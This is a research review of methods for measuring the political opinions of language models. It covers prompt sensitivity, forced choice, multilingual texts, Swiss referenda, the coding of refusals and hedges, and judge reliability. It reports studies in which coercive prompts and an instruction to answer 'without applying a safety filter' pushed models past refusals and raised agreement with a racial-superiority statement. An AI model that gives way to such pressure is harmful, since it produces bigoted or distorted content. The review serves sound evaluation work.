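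Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as the 165 human participants, or more so. Across related questions on American topics, Llama 3 70B had an average score of 0.19 and the participants 0.29, where a lower score means more consistent answers. Scores differed widely between topics. Llama 3 scored about 0 on women's rights and about 0.4, close to the maximum, on euthanasia.

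The comparison with people favours the models. Participants could only choose an answer, so a person who changed sides got an inconsistency score of 0.46. A model that moved from 60% "supports" to 60% "opposes" also changed its preferred answer, but the same formula would give it a score of only 0.07. If models without post-training spread their probabilities more evenly, this may also help explain why they usually looked more consistent than the finished versions.

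Moore and colleagues also found that models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones. In the English questions on American topics, however, "yes" meant support for 94% of the uncontroversial questions but only 65% of the controversial ones. A model that always said yes would therefore look more consistent on a topic like Thanksgiving than on one like euthanasia. This could explain part of the gap in consistency across related questions, but not the gap across paraphrases of one question.

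### What forced choice gains and distorts

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that ten of the twelve earlier papers that gave language models the Political Compass Test used prompts meant to make them pick one of its four answers. To see what happens without that pressure, they gave the test's 62 propositions to ten models at temperature 0, listing the four options but not requiring a choice.

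Three of the four GPT models and Zephyr, a small open model, gave no valid answers, and the fourth GPT model gave one. The Llama 2 models answered between 6.5% and 45% of the propositions, and two versions of Mistral 7B answered 76% and 71%. In 95 of 100 sampled invalid replies, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. Only 6 of the 100 were refusals, while 63 argued both sides and 22 argued one side.

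Röttger and colleagues then added increasingly forceful instructions, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die. The models reacted very differently:

- Mistral 7B v0.1 gave a valid answer to every proposition under every instruction.
- The GPT-3.5 models answered at least 81% of the propositions.
- The Llama 2 models obeyed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned harm.
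- The GPT-4 models gave few or no valid answers whatever the instruction.

Forced choice is useful because every item gets a score, no judge has to interpret free text, and researchers can compare the results with those of parties or voters. The Political Compass also requires it for scoring.

When a prompt allows only agreement or disagreement, the result no longer shows how willing the model was to answer. Suppose that, without this restriction, a model sets out both sides 95% of the time, agrees 3% of the time and disagrees 2% of the time. If the restriction leaves the ratio of agreement to disagreement unchanged, the result is 60% to 40%. This looks like a moderate preference, but it is based on only 5% of the model's unrestricted answers. Reading token probabilities does not avoid the problem. Debevc and colleagues, for example, kept only the probabilities of the four answer options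 and rescaled them to add up to 100%.

#### Whether forced choice reveals a hidden opinion

Some researchers have defended forced-choice prompts as a way to get around a model's trained reluctance to answer. Ghafouri and colleagues (2023), quoted by Röttger and colleagues, wrote that such a prompt gives the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases". If the model already has an opinion, it should take the same side however the researcher words the instruction to choose, and also in open-ended answers.

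Röttger and colleagues tested the first of these predictions on the two models that complied best, using ten versions of the opening question, such as "What is your opinion" and "What is your view". Mistral 7B contradicted itself on 14 of the 62 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Its position on the compass moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) between two of the phrasings. For both models, the largest shift between phrasings was greater than the distance between where the test placed Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

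The evidence on the second prediction is mixed. Röttger and colleagues report that answers changed again in open-ended responses. Moore and colleagues, who used Llama 3 to judge the stance of the texts, found that most models were only somewhat less consistent in open-ended responses than in multiple choice.

Forced answers therefore carry some information, but the hidden-opinion claim is too strong. Mistral never changed sides on 48 propositions and GPT-3.5 never did on 39, and both models stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the compass throughout. Forced choice could detect a steady tendency on those propositions, but on the others a synonym was enough to change the side, so there was no settled opinion to reveal. Even a steady tendency is only evidence of what a model picks when forced to choose, and doesn't show that it would volunteer that position to a user who asked an ordinary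 question.

### The Political Compass under 300 prompt configurations

Ten phrasings cover only one way that prompts differ. Debevc and colleagues tested 300 combinations that varied several features at once, including the introduction and the order of the options. This design estimates each feature's average effect well, but not every interaction between features. Changing the language often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point axes. The instruction, the introduction and the option order also had detectable effects on both axes in the seven models larger than the smallest one.

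One of the introductions included an instruction to accept the premise of each statement "without applying a safety filter". In a version of the test where the models wrote a reply before choosing an option, this introduction raised agreement with a statement of racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps on the four-step scale, with increases in all 12 model variants. Adding such a line to reduce refusals may therefore also change the answers.

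Qwen models gave steadier results when they reasoned before answering, but their scores also shifted. In 24 matched comparisons, the typical spread of the social score across prompts was 44% smaller with reasoning, and the average economic score was 0.33 points further left. Because of this shift, the steadier results were not simply more precise measurements of the same position. The two modes also used different temperatures and length limits, so reasoning may not be the only cause of these differences.

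### Neutral texts in 16 languages

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from nine developers in five countries to write texts instead of answering questionnaires. The prompts covered 14 topics in 16 languages. Each combination of model, language and topic is a "cell", and the study has 2,464 cells and about 74,000 texts.

For each cell the model wrote ten texts in favour of a position, ten against it and ten that were supposed to be neutral. A typical prompt for the first group was "Write a news article about climate change focusing on mitigation, supporting environmental policies." Amayuelas and colleagues then located the neutral texts between the other two groups:

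1. Three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, processed every text.
2. For each cell and each embedding model, a logistic regression learned to separate the texts in favour from those against.
3. The regression scored each neutral text as *s* = 2 / (1 + e^(−*x·β*)) − 1, where *x* is the text's list of numbers and *β* the learned weights. A score near +1 means that the text resembles those in favour, and a score near −1 that it resembles those against.
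4. The scores from the three embedding models were put on a common scale and averaged over the ten neutral texts. The result is the cell's neutral point.

The method compares a model only with its own arguments in the same language, so nobody has to decide which texts are left-wing or what the political centre is.

| Source of variation in the neutral texts' scores | Share of total variance |
|---|---|
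| Differences within a cell | 88.0% |
| Language, alone or together with topic | 7.4% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% |
| Model, alone or in any combination | 1.4% |

#### Variation within a cell

Amayuelas and colleagues attribute the 88% share within cells to how the prompts were worded. To rule out random sampling, they regenerated the neutral texts of five models at temperature 0. The share for these models hardly changed, from 87.3% at the normal temperature of 0.7 to 86.8%. A single text is therefore a poor estimate of a model's usual position.

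The ten prompts in a cell differ in subtopic and genre as well as wording, though, so this is not a pure paraphrase test. On crime, one prompt might request a news article about policing and another a report about rehabilitation, and a sensible writer would treat these differently. The subtopic, sentence frame and wording of the stance together explained only 6% of the variation within cells. Prompt effects shared by all the models could account for at most 45%. The rest may include individual models' reactions to particular prompts, but also errors in the scores, since each regression was trained on only 20 texts.

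A small study with human readers suggests that such errors are considerable. Three raters judged texts in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian on a five-point scale from clear opposition to clear support. For individual texts, the raters' judgments correlated with the computed scores at between 0.31 and 0.37, while the two raters of the English texts correlated with each other at 0.64. Averaging by topic raised the correlation with the computed scores to between 0.51 and 0.77. The measure is therefore usable for averages over many texts but not for a single text, and nobody has checked it against readers in the other twelve languages.

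#### Language against model

The other 12% of the variance is systematic. Terms involving language account for 62% of this systematic variance, and terms involving the model account for 12%. When Amayuelas and colleagues dropped every cell in which a model had declined a request, the language share rose to 69.5%, so refusals do not explain the difference.

Very little of the language effect is a lean that stays the same across topics. For all 11 models, neutral texts about public transport were much closer to the supporting side in Chinese than in Portuguese, but on other topics the gap between these two languages shrank or reversed. A researcher therefore could not apply a single correction to all results in Chinese.

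By contrast, most of the variance in Hanna and Hanna's Political Compass runs came from differences between models. The two results are compatible because Hanna and Hanna used one prompt in one language, so their runs could not show a language effect. The neutral point also removes most differences in overall outlook. Two models could have the same neutral point even if one's texts were all well to the left of the other's. The five-to-one ratio therefore doesn't show that all models have much the same politics.

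The translations add uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the prompt phrases once, and all the models received the same wording, which may partly explain why the average of ten models predicted the language pattern of the eleventh fairly well (correlation 0.61). To check the effect of word choice, Amayuelas and colleagues compared neutral prompts that used near-synonyms such as "about" and "regarding". Changing this one expression moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for a change of language and 0.09 for a change of model. A new translation would change several phrases at once, so translation choices could plausibly account for a good part of the language effect, but testing this would require a second, independent set of translations.

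### A questionnaire and 48 Swiss referenda

Switzerland offers a more natural test because its government publishes official explanations of each referendum in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models the official texts for 48 national votes between 2021 and 2026 and told them to answer only yes or no. The models ran at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost all the short German versions, which left eight models for the main analysis.

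GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% of the proposals, Claude Opus 4.6 on 94%, Llama 4 Maverick on 58% and Mistral Large on 50%. These figures leave out refusals, so a model that refused in one language could still count as consistent. Mistral answered yes on 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, but it refused 42% of the Romansh questions. Counting every refusal as a no would lower the Romansh figure to about 48%, still far above the German one.

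#### Two models that nearly always voted no

In German, Grok 4.20 voted no on 94% of the proposals and Mistral Large on 83%. Barmettler found no statistically significant difference in either model's rejection rate between proposals where yes was the progressive answer and those where yes was the conservative one. Grok rejected 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, while Mistral rejected 78% and 88%.

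Barmettler interprets this as aversion to change. The German results fit that interpretation, but they could also reflect a preference for the word "no". Mistral's many yes votes in Romansh count against a general aversion to change. A reversed question, such as whether the law should stay as it is, would distinguish the two explanations. A model averse to change would answer "yes", while one that favours the word "no" would still answer "no".

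#### Two instruments, two political positions

Barmettler also gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, the Swiss counterpart of the Wahl-O-Mat, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. Agreement was generally highest with the left-wing parties and fell towards the right. On the referenda, the eight models tended to agree most with parties in the centre. Their average agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 percentage points higher than with the centrist party Die Mitte on Smartvote, but 22 points lower on the referenda.

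Barmettler concludes from this that a left-wing lean on abstract questions does not carry over to concrete decisions. The finding is a reason to be cautious about predicting a model's votes from a questionnaire, but it does not show that any model contradicted itself. Smartvote and the referenda covered different proposals, and a person can support a principle and still reject a particular bill. Smartvote also offered four possible answers, while the referenda offered two.

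Some models may also have remembered the referendum results. GPT-5.4 matched the outcome in 98% of the votes. For six models with known release dates, Barmettler found no significant drop in the match rate on votes held after their release, but there were few such votes. Memory of the outcomes would not explain why the same model answered differently in Italian and German.

### Coherence across issues

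Once an answer has survived these tests, a researcher can check whether it fits with the model's other answers. Ceron and colleagues did this with the statements that passed their filter. The larger models' answers supported environmental protection, a bigger welfare state and a liberal society, which are usually left-wing positions. Most of these models also gave answers supporting law and order, usually a right-wing position. Their answers on migration showed no clear position.

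Aldahoul and colleagues compared models' and people's answers to the same 46 items from a large survey of American voters. They coded conservative answers as +1 and liberal answers as −1, and calculated the variance. If a share *p* of the answers is conservative, the variance is 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 when all the answers are on one side and 1 when they are evenly split.

They used the actual votes of members of Congress and Supreme Court justices. They coded whether each member sided with the majority of their own party, and whether each justice sided with the majority of justices appointed by the same party. For models on the same bills and cases, they coded whether the model sided with the Republican or the Democratic majority. The last column of the table gives the split of answers that would produce each variance.

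| Group | Variance | Equivalent split |
|---|---|---|
| Voters, median | 0.79 | 73 to 27 |
| Strong partisans, average | 0.61 | 81 to 19 |
| Models on the survey, average | 0.60 | 82 to 18 |
| Members of Congress, median | 0.19 | 95 to 5 |
| Supreme Court justices, median | 0.30 | 92 to 8 |
| Models on bills in Congress, median | 0.66 | 79 to 21 |
| Models on Supreme Court cases, median | 0.99 | 55 to 45 |

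On the survey, models were about as coherent as strong partisans and more coherent than the typical voter, though Mistral Large, for example, took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion and a strongly conservative one on policing. On court cases, the models' votes split almost as evenly as coin tosses. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that the text of a case rarely makes clear which side is conservative. But legislators and justices are compared with a group they belong to, and legislators usually know how their party wants them to vote. Their low variance partly reflects party discipline, which models are not subject to.

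Post-training appears to increase this kind of coherence. Aldahoul and colleagues tested three model families before and after post-training. The untuned models' answers were at least as mixed as the median voter's, while the tuned models were about as coherent as strong partisans. Moore and colleagues found untuned models more consistent than tuned ones, but they measured whether related questions got similar answers, not whether the answers matched a party's programme.

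A model can depart from a party's programme without being at fault, because parties combine positions for historical and tactical reasons as well as logical ones. Aldahoul and colleagues cite classic studies in which fewer than 20% of voters held ideologically consistent views. A variance near 1 could easily come from a model that judged each issue on its merits, one that answered at random, or one whose developer had balanced its answers between the parties. The wording tests have to come first because the variance alone cannot distinguish these cases.

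Some combinations of answers are faulty by any standard, such as supporting lower taxes, higher spending and a smaller deficit without explaining where the money will come from. To detect this kind of conflict, a researcher needs the model's reasons as well as its answers, but a questionnaire with fixed options collects only the answers.

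## Telling refusals, neutral answers and unusable outputs apart

A person or program has to decide whether each reply states a position, and which one, before the stability or coherence of a model's answers can be calculated. The German audit used one code, −1, for both persistent refusals and nonsense. Many replies from chat models are neither refusals nor nonsense but still state no position.

### Eleven replies to one item

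The table gives invented replies to the item "A general speed limit should apply on all highways."

| Class | Reply | Position on the item |
|---|---|---|
| Clear answer | "Yes. A general limit would save lives." | Agree |
| Hedged answer | "On balance I would introduce a limit, although many drivers would lose time." | Agree |
| Neutral answer | "Neutral." | Neutral |
| Endorsed middle position | "The best solution is a limit on busy stretches and none elsewhere." | Neutral, or disagree if read literally |
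| Partial answer | "Near cities a limit makes sense." | Only on part of it |
| No-position answer | "Supporters expect fewer deaths. Opponents value the freedom to choose." | None |
| Refusal | "I can't discuss political questions." | None |
| Claim to have no views | "As an AI, I don't have opinions on speed limits." | None |
| Factual evasion | "Germany has no general limit, only a recommended speed of 130 km/h." | None |
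| Deflection | "What matters most is that drivers keep their distance." | None |
| Invalid output | "A general speed lim" | None |

A neutral answer states a middle position, while a no-position answer only describes the debate. A one-word answer of "neutral" is hard to interpret when the prompt forces a choice, because a model that would otherwise decline may pick it as the closest option.

The compromise in the fourth row counts as a neutral answer in the broad sense, but it contradicts the word "all" in the item, so a voter with this view might choose either "neutral" or "disagree". Coders should record the compromise itself and score it by a rule the researchers fixed before they saw the replies.

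A coder can separate hedged answers from no-position answers by deleting the qualifications. If a sentence in favour of one side remains, the reply is a hedged answer. A claim to have no views is a kind of refusal, but it is worth coding separately because its wording may hint at why the model refused.

### A decision tree

A coder can sort most replies by asking these questions in order:

1. Is the output readable and related to the item? If not, it is an **invalid output**. So is a reply that breaks off before it has either stated a position or declined to.
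2. Does it say what should happen, or which option is better, for the item as a whole? If not, go to question 4.
3. What does it favour?
   - one side, without reservations: **clear answer**
   - one side, with qualifications or opposing arguments: **hedged answer**
   - a compromise: **endorsed middle position**
   - the neutral option, or the view that both sides are equally right: **neutral answer**
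4. Does it take a position on part of the item? If so, it is a **partial answer**.
5. Does it set out arguments for more than one side? If so, it is a **no-position answer**.
6. Does it decline to answer or to give a view? If so, it is a **refusal**, or a **claim to have no views** if that is the only reason it gives.
7. Does it state facts about the subject of the item? If so, it is a **factual evasion**. If it moves to a neighbouring subject, it is a **deflection**.

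The order of questions 5 and 6 greatly affects how many replies count as refusals. In the sample from Röttger and colleagues, most replies without a valid choice contained both a disclaimer and arguments for each side. If question 6 came first, all of these would count as refusals. Coders should therefore classify each reply by its content and record separately whether it contains a disclaimer.

Question 2 is deliberately strict. "A limit would reduce deaths and noise" suggests agreement, but it does not say that the limit should be introduced, so it counts as a factual evasion. A looser rule would capture more implied positions, but coders would disagree more often. Recording which side the facts support preserves this information.

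### Is "both sides have merit" a position?

"Both sides have merit" usually means only that each side has some good arguments. That is compatible with agreeing, disagreeing or being undecided, so the reply is a no-position answer. "Both sides are equally strong" is a judgement about how the arguments compare, so it is a neutral answer.

Judging two sides equal needs as much justification as favoring one. *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (Venugopal, 2026) discusses questions whose premises fit more than one answer. In one example, the user asks whether a scholarship should go to student A, who has better grades, or student B, who has greater financial need. The prompt does not say how much grades and need should count.

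Venugopal warns that "both options are equally good" may be an unsupported claim. Suppose grades have weight α and need has weight 1 − α. If A scores 1 for grades and 0 for need, and B the reverse, their totals are α and 1 − α. The two are equally deserving only if α is exactly 0.5, which nothing in the prompt supports.

The paper's larger thesis is that a reply to such a question cannot always be strictly correct, free of unsupported preferences and decisive at once. This follows almost directly from its definitions, since one rules out choosing without a justified preference and another requires a choice. The thesis is a logical point and doesn't show how often models make unsupported claims of balance. Political items also differ from the scholarship example because a model can use facts that the prompt leaves out.

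Venugopal recommends conditional answers, such as "If preventing deaths matters most to you, agree; if free choice does, disagree." This may be the most helpful reply, but a coder should still classify it as a no-position answer because it leaves the choice of criterion to the user. A request for clarification also takes no position. The tree would classify it as a deflection, but it is worth recording separately because it might lead to an answer in a real conversation.

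### "I have no opinions, but the evidence favours a limit"

A reply that gives a disclaimer and then says which option is better is a hedged answer, because a reader can easily choose the matching response option. "I have no opinions, but the evidence shows that limits reduce deaths" is different, because someone can accept that finding and still oppose a general limit.

A study of neutrality may judge the same reply by another standard. In its benchmark on the 2026 Brazilian election, the company Vetto uses a rubric that checks whether a model declines to take sides without "leaking a partial endorsement" through hedging, tone or one-sided language. By that standard, the reply that favours a limit is a failed refusal. Both codings are reasonable, since the first records which position a reader can find in the text and the second records whether the model managed to withhold one.

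### Nine labels for political interviews

Political scientists studied evasive answers long before chat models existed. *I Never Said That* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2024) turned this work into a two-level scheme for interviews with politicians. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition based on that scheme. The material is 3,445 questions and answers from interviews with four US presidents between 2006 and 2023.

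| Main class | Label | Meaning | Closest class for a chat reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | Gives the information in the form requested | Clear, hedged or neutral answer |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | Conveys an answer without stating it | Factual evasion that favours one side |
| Ambivalent | General | Is less specific than the question | No exact match |
| Ambivalent | Partial | Gives half an answer | Partial answer |
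| Ambivalent | Dodging | Ignores the question | Deflection |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | Takes up the topic, then shifts the focus | Deflection |
| Clear non-reply | Declining | Openly refuses to answer | Refusal |
| Clear non-reply | Ignorance | Admits to not knowing | No exact match |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | Asks for more details | No exact match |

*PolERo* (Ștefan and Nisioi, 2026) applies the scheme to interviews with Romanian presidents and gives an example of deflection. A journalist asked whether forests were a matter of national security. The president replied that they were a matter of national spirit and expressed confidence that things would improve. The reply is about forests but does not answer the question about security.

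The scheme fits chat replies badly. It has no label for a balanced list of arguments, although this was the most common kind of reply in the sample from Röttger and colleagues. It has a label for "I don't know" but not for "I don't have opinions", which is a different claim. It also has no class for invalid outputs, because politicians do not produce empty or malformed text.

The "ambivalent" class includes implicit answers, from which a reader can often infer a position, as well as complete changes of subject. Counting every ambivalent reply as a non-answer would therefore overstate the non-answer rate.

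#### How well people and programs apply the nine labels

Three annotators labelled the same 317 interview answers, and Thomas and colleagues calculated kappa for each pair of classes. Kappa was 0.97 between clear replies and clear non-replies, but only 0.71 between clear and ambivalent replies and 0.65 between ambivalent replies and clear non-replies. Among the nine finer labels, annotators had particular trouble with "general" and "implicit", where kappa was 0.43. In the Romanian interviews, overall kappa was 0.84 for the three classes and 0.68 for the nine labels, but kappa for deflection alone was 0.36.

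The competition ranked programs by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The F1 score for a label is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where precision (*P*) is the share of the program's uses of that label that are right, and recall (*R*) is the share of the label's true cases that the program found.

The best system scored 0.89 on the three classes and 0.68 on the nine labels. These scores are somewhat generous because the organisers accepted a label if it matched any annotator's. In their overview, the organisers report that their own baseline also scored 0.68 on the nine labels. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Tan and Thien, 2026) cites revised baselines of 0.82 for the three classes and 0.57 for the nine labels, which would put the best system ahead on both.

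The winning team predicted the nine labels first and then merged them into the three classes. This suggests that a detailed scheme can help even if the final analysis needs only a few categories, but it does not help every model. In Ștefan and Nisioi's tests on the English interviews, merging raised GPT-5.4's three-class score from 0.70 to 0.76 and lowered that of Google's Gemma 4 from 0.72 to 0.66.

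Errors mostly involved the ambivalent class. *AsymVerify at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Kawada, 2026) gives a full count of errors for one version of the second-place system, which mislabelled 76 of 308 answers. In 42 cases it labelled an ambivalent answer as clear, in 22 it labelled a clear answer as ambivalent, and in only 2 it confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply. As a result, it counted 99 clear replies when there were 79.

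Tan and Thien found the same tendency in their best system, which classified 42% of the implicit answers as explicit. It correctly identified only 19% of the answers that ignored the question, and usually labelled the rest as another kind of ambivalent answer. A fluent reply on the right topic can easily look like an answer, which is a serious problem for research on chat models because their replies are almost always fluent and on topic.

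### Separate scales for compliance and hedging

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as requests to argue for Democratic and for Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as the judge, compared how helpful the two replies in each pair were and rated each reply separately for compliance and hedging.

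Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* includes a rubric for rating replies on compliance and hedging. The compliance scale runs from literal compliance to unhelpful non-compliance. Caveats, warnings and apologies do not count against a reply that does what the user asked. The hedging scale runs from 1, a direct and confident argument, to 5, a reply with so many reservations that its position is hard to find. A rating of 4 or 5 counts as a refusal on the compliance scale and as hedging on the hedging scale.

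Separate scales for refusal and for acknowledging opposing views show combinations that a single list of classes would hide. Claude Opus 4.1 refused only 5% of the time but acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its replies. Llama 4 Maverick refused more often (9%) and acknowledged opposing views less often (31%).

For questionnaire research, the main gap is that neither scale records whether the model took a position of its own. Most of the prompts ask for a piece of work, such as a persuasive essay, which a model can write without endorsing it. Some ask whether the model would support a policy. If the model replies to such a question with a balanced overview, it discusses the subject without answering the question, and the compliance scale does not make clear how to rate that reply. The top of the hedging scale also combines answers that take no position with heavily hedged ones. Neither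 scale has a category for neutral answers or invalid outputs.

#### How much depends on the judge

Anthropic had other models repeat part of the grading. On even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 92% of cases, while human graders agreed with each other in 85% of cases in a similar comparison. However, most pairs were even-handed, so two judges would often agree by chance. The two models' kappa was 0.55, which implies chance agreement of about 82% if it refers to the same ratings as the 92%.

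The judges also used different thresholds for hedging. To match GPT-5's labels, Anthropic had to count a reply as hedged when Claude gave that label a probability of at least 10%, instead of the usual 50%. Hedging rates from different judges are therefore not comparable unless someone has calibrated the judges against each other.

According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one said little more than that the issue was complex and people disagreed about it. Claude did not, because that reply failed to do what the user had asked.

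Amayuelas and colleagues used a similar rubric for their multilingual texts and found even larger differences. They had three judges from different developers grade the same pairs, and the share rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. The strictest judge found about five times as many uneven pairs as the most lenient. All three agreed on which topics had the most uneven pairs and which side the models favoured there. The judges' ratings are better evidence for comparisons between topics than for the overall rate.

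### Keyword rules, detectors, judges and human coders

*Keyword rules* search a reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". They take little compute and anyone can reproduce them, but they miss refusals that are worded differently and, especially in political research, flag replies that aren't refusals. For example, a widely used list of 31 phrases from the safety benchmark HarmBench includes "As an AI", so it would count "As an AI I have no opinions, but the evidence favours a limit" as a refusal.

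Researchers can remove false positives by checking phrase matches by hand. Amayuelas and colleagues did this with separate phrase lists for their 16 languages and confirmed 790 refusals, about 1% of all texts. This check does not find refusals that the lists missed, so the true number may be higher.

Rules work better when the expected answer is simple. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten models European Social Survey questions with numerical scales and used rules to extract the number from each reply. Of 127 hand-checked replies that contained more than a number, most were refusals or invalid answers, and the rules were right for 97.6% of the 127. Across 20 runs per question, the reported refusal rate ranged from 0.8% for a Mistral Large model to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7.

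*Stance detectors* are programs that label a text as for or against something. Kawada distinguishes this from detecting evasion, which means determining whether the speaker made a commitment at all. A detector with the labels "for", "against" and "neutral" has to put refusals, balanced overviews and real neutral answers in the same class. It can measure which side an answer takes once another method has established that the answer takes a side.

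Smaller *trained classifiers* can detect refusals or evasion directly, but *Measuring What Matters* (2025) cautions that ready-made refusal classifiers are trained on generic data and may miss how a particular application declines to answer. In the SemEval competition, the best such classifiers scored 0.81 on the three classes and 0.50 on the nine labels, well behind the best systems built on large language models.

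Judges can follow a detailed definition and recognise indirect refusals. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), a judge sorted replies into help, deflection and outright refusal, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human reviewers (kappas of 0.89 and 0.93). Agreement was much lower on whether a reply engaged with the substance of the case (0.59 and 0.51), and the judge labelled too many replies as engaging. This is similar to the main error in the interview task, where systems labelled evasive answers as clear.

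Human coders are the standard for evaluating all the other methods, but they too disagree about intermediate categories such as partial refusal. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), annotators agreed on 97% of refusals, 79% of compliant replies and only 49% of partial refusals. Overall agreement was still 96% because 86% of the replies were refusals, so a single agreement figure can hide low agreement on a less common category.

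Annotators do not always disagree about partial replies. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), two annotators agreed on all 100 replies when classifying each as full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance. Most of these cases were easy, though, since 77 of the replies were non-compliant. Both studies used potentially harmful requests, and neither shows how well people would distinguish an answer that takes no position from a hedged one.

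Some published accuracy figures also leave out the difficult replies. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the WildGuard classifier against three annotators. The classifier matched them on 96.3% of the replies they all agreed on, but on only 89.5% of all replies. The disputed replies asked for clarification or stated a limitation and then offered partial help.

### Weak answers that look inconsistent

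Coarse labels can make a model look less consistent than it is. *Whose Side Are You On?* offers some evidence from 4,600 posts on X by politicians in 23 countries. For each post, a model answered five multiple-choice prompts about its stance, with the options support, oppose, neutral and not sure. It also wrote a reply to the politician and a comment to accompany a quotation of the post. A judge model, Gemma 3 27B, labelled both texts using the same four options.

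The labels often disagreed. At least four of the five multiple-choice answers matched in 73% of 2,000 tests of the smaller Gemma 3 12B. The reply and the comment also had the same label as those answers in only 49% of those tests.

Two annotators then examined 30 disagreements, with three labels each. Among the 90 labels, they found 3 mistakes by the judge and 22 cases where the model expressed its view weakly, indirectly or with qualifications. They also found 10 responses that missed the main point of the post, 9 that cited insufficient information and 5 refusals. All 5 refusals came from the multiple-choice prompts, which had no option for declining, so they probably appear in the data as "neutral" or "not sure".

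Suppose a model writes in every run that a speed limit "would probably help, though the objections are serious". If the judge labels this as support 60% of the time and as neutral 40% of the time, two runs would get the same label only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and the model would appear unstable although its position never changed.

"Neutral" and "not sure" answers do not account for all of the inconsistency. Excluding them raised Gemma 3 12B's agreement across the five multiple-choice prompts from 49.5% to 68.2%. Removing two of the four labels was bound to raise agreement somewhat, and the remaining disagreements were between support and opposition.

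The 30 cases cover the six most common patterns of disagreement, so the counts do not estimate how often each cause occurs in the whole benchmark. The judge may also be less reliable than its 3 mistakes suggest, since it mislabelled 4 of 35 replies and 7 of 35 comments in a separate check. Researchers can reduce the problem by adding labels for weak support and weak opposition, and reporting changes between support and opposition separately from changes to or from neutral.

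### How labelling errors change a refusal rate

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, used the same 200 replies to compare two ways of detecting refusals, the HarmBench phrase list and a judge trained to recognise refusals. People had identified 94 of the replies as refusals. The published precision and recall are enough to reconstruct the counts for each method.

| | Phrase list: refusal | Phrase list: no refusal | Judge: refusal | Judge: no refusal |
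|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 true refusals | 53 | 41 | 87 | 7 |
| 106 other replies | 4 | 102 | 13 | 93 |
| Refusal rate reported | 28.5% | | 50.0% | |

The true refusal rate was 47%. The phrase list missed 41 refusals, mostly indirect ones, and its estimate was far too low. The judge wrongly labelled 13 answers as refusals and missed 7 actual refusals, but these errors partly cancelled out, so its total was close to the true number.

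The judge would not be so accurate on a questionnaire that models rarely refuse. If the true refusal rate is *r*, the reported rate is

reported rate = *s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)

where *s* is the share of true refusals that the method detects and *f* is the share of other replies that it wrongly labels as refusals. For the phrase list, *s* is 56.4% and *f* is 3.8%. For the judge, they are 92.6% and 12.3%.

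| True refusal rate | Phrase list reports | Judge reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.8% | 12.3% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 14.3% | 28.3% |
| 47% | 28.5% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 45.9% | 76.5% |

When 5% of replies are refusals, the judge's count is more than three times the true number, because it mislabels some of the other 95% as refusals. The phrase list's count happens to be closer, although the list still misses almost half of the refusals.

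A researcher who knows both error rates can calculate the true rate: *r* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). With the judge's error rates, a reported 16.3% becomes 5%. The accuracy of this correction depends on the hand-labelled sample used to estimate the error rates. With 106 non-refusals, the 95% margin of error on the false-alarm rate is about 6 percentage points, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from 0 to 12%. With 1,000 non-refusals and the same false-alarm rate, the range would narrow to about 3% to 7%.

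The hand-labelled sample should come from the political replies, because a false-alarm rate measured on biosecurity prompts is a poor guide to the rate on replies full of disclaimers and balanced arguments. The sample should also cover each model separately. If two models each refuse 40% of the items, but a phrase list catches 90% of one model's refusals and 50% of the other's, the measured refusal rates will be 36% and 20%, even with no false alarms.

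## How the treatment of non-answers changes a result

After labelling the replies, a researcher has to decide how to count the non-answers. Suppose a model receives the item "A general speed limit should apply on all highways" 100 times. It agrees in 20 runs, disagrees in 10 and gives no answer in the other 70. The result is 67% agreement if the non-answers are dropped, a nearly neutral score of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 if they are scored as neutral, and a 20% match with a party that wants the limit if they are counted as mismatches.

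### Five treatments of the same runs

The table scores agree as 1 and disagree as 0.

| Treatment | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the non-answers | 20 of 30 answers agree, or 67% | The 70 runs would have split like the other 30 |
| Retry, up to ten attempts in all | About 65% agree, 32% disagree, 3% unanswered | The same, and later attempts are equivalent to the first |
| Score at the midpoint | (20 × 1 + 10 × 0 + 70 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.55 | No answer means the same as a neutral answer |
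| Count as a mismatch | 20% match with a party that agrees, 10% with one that disagrees | No answer is as far from a party as the opposite answer |
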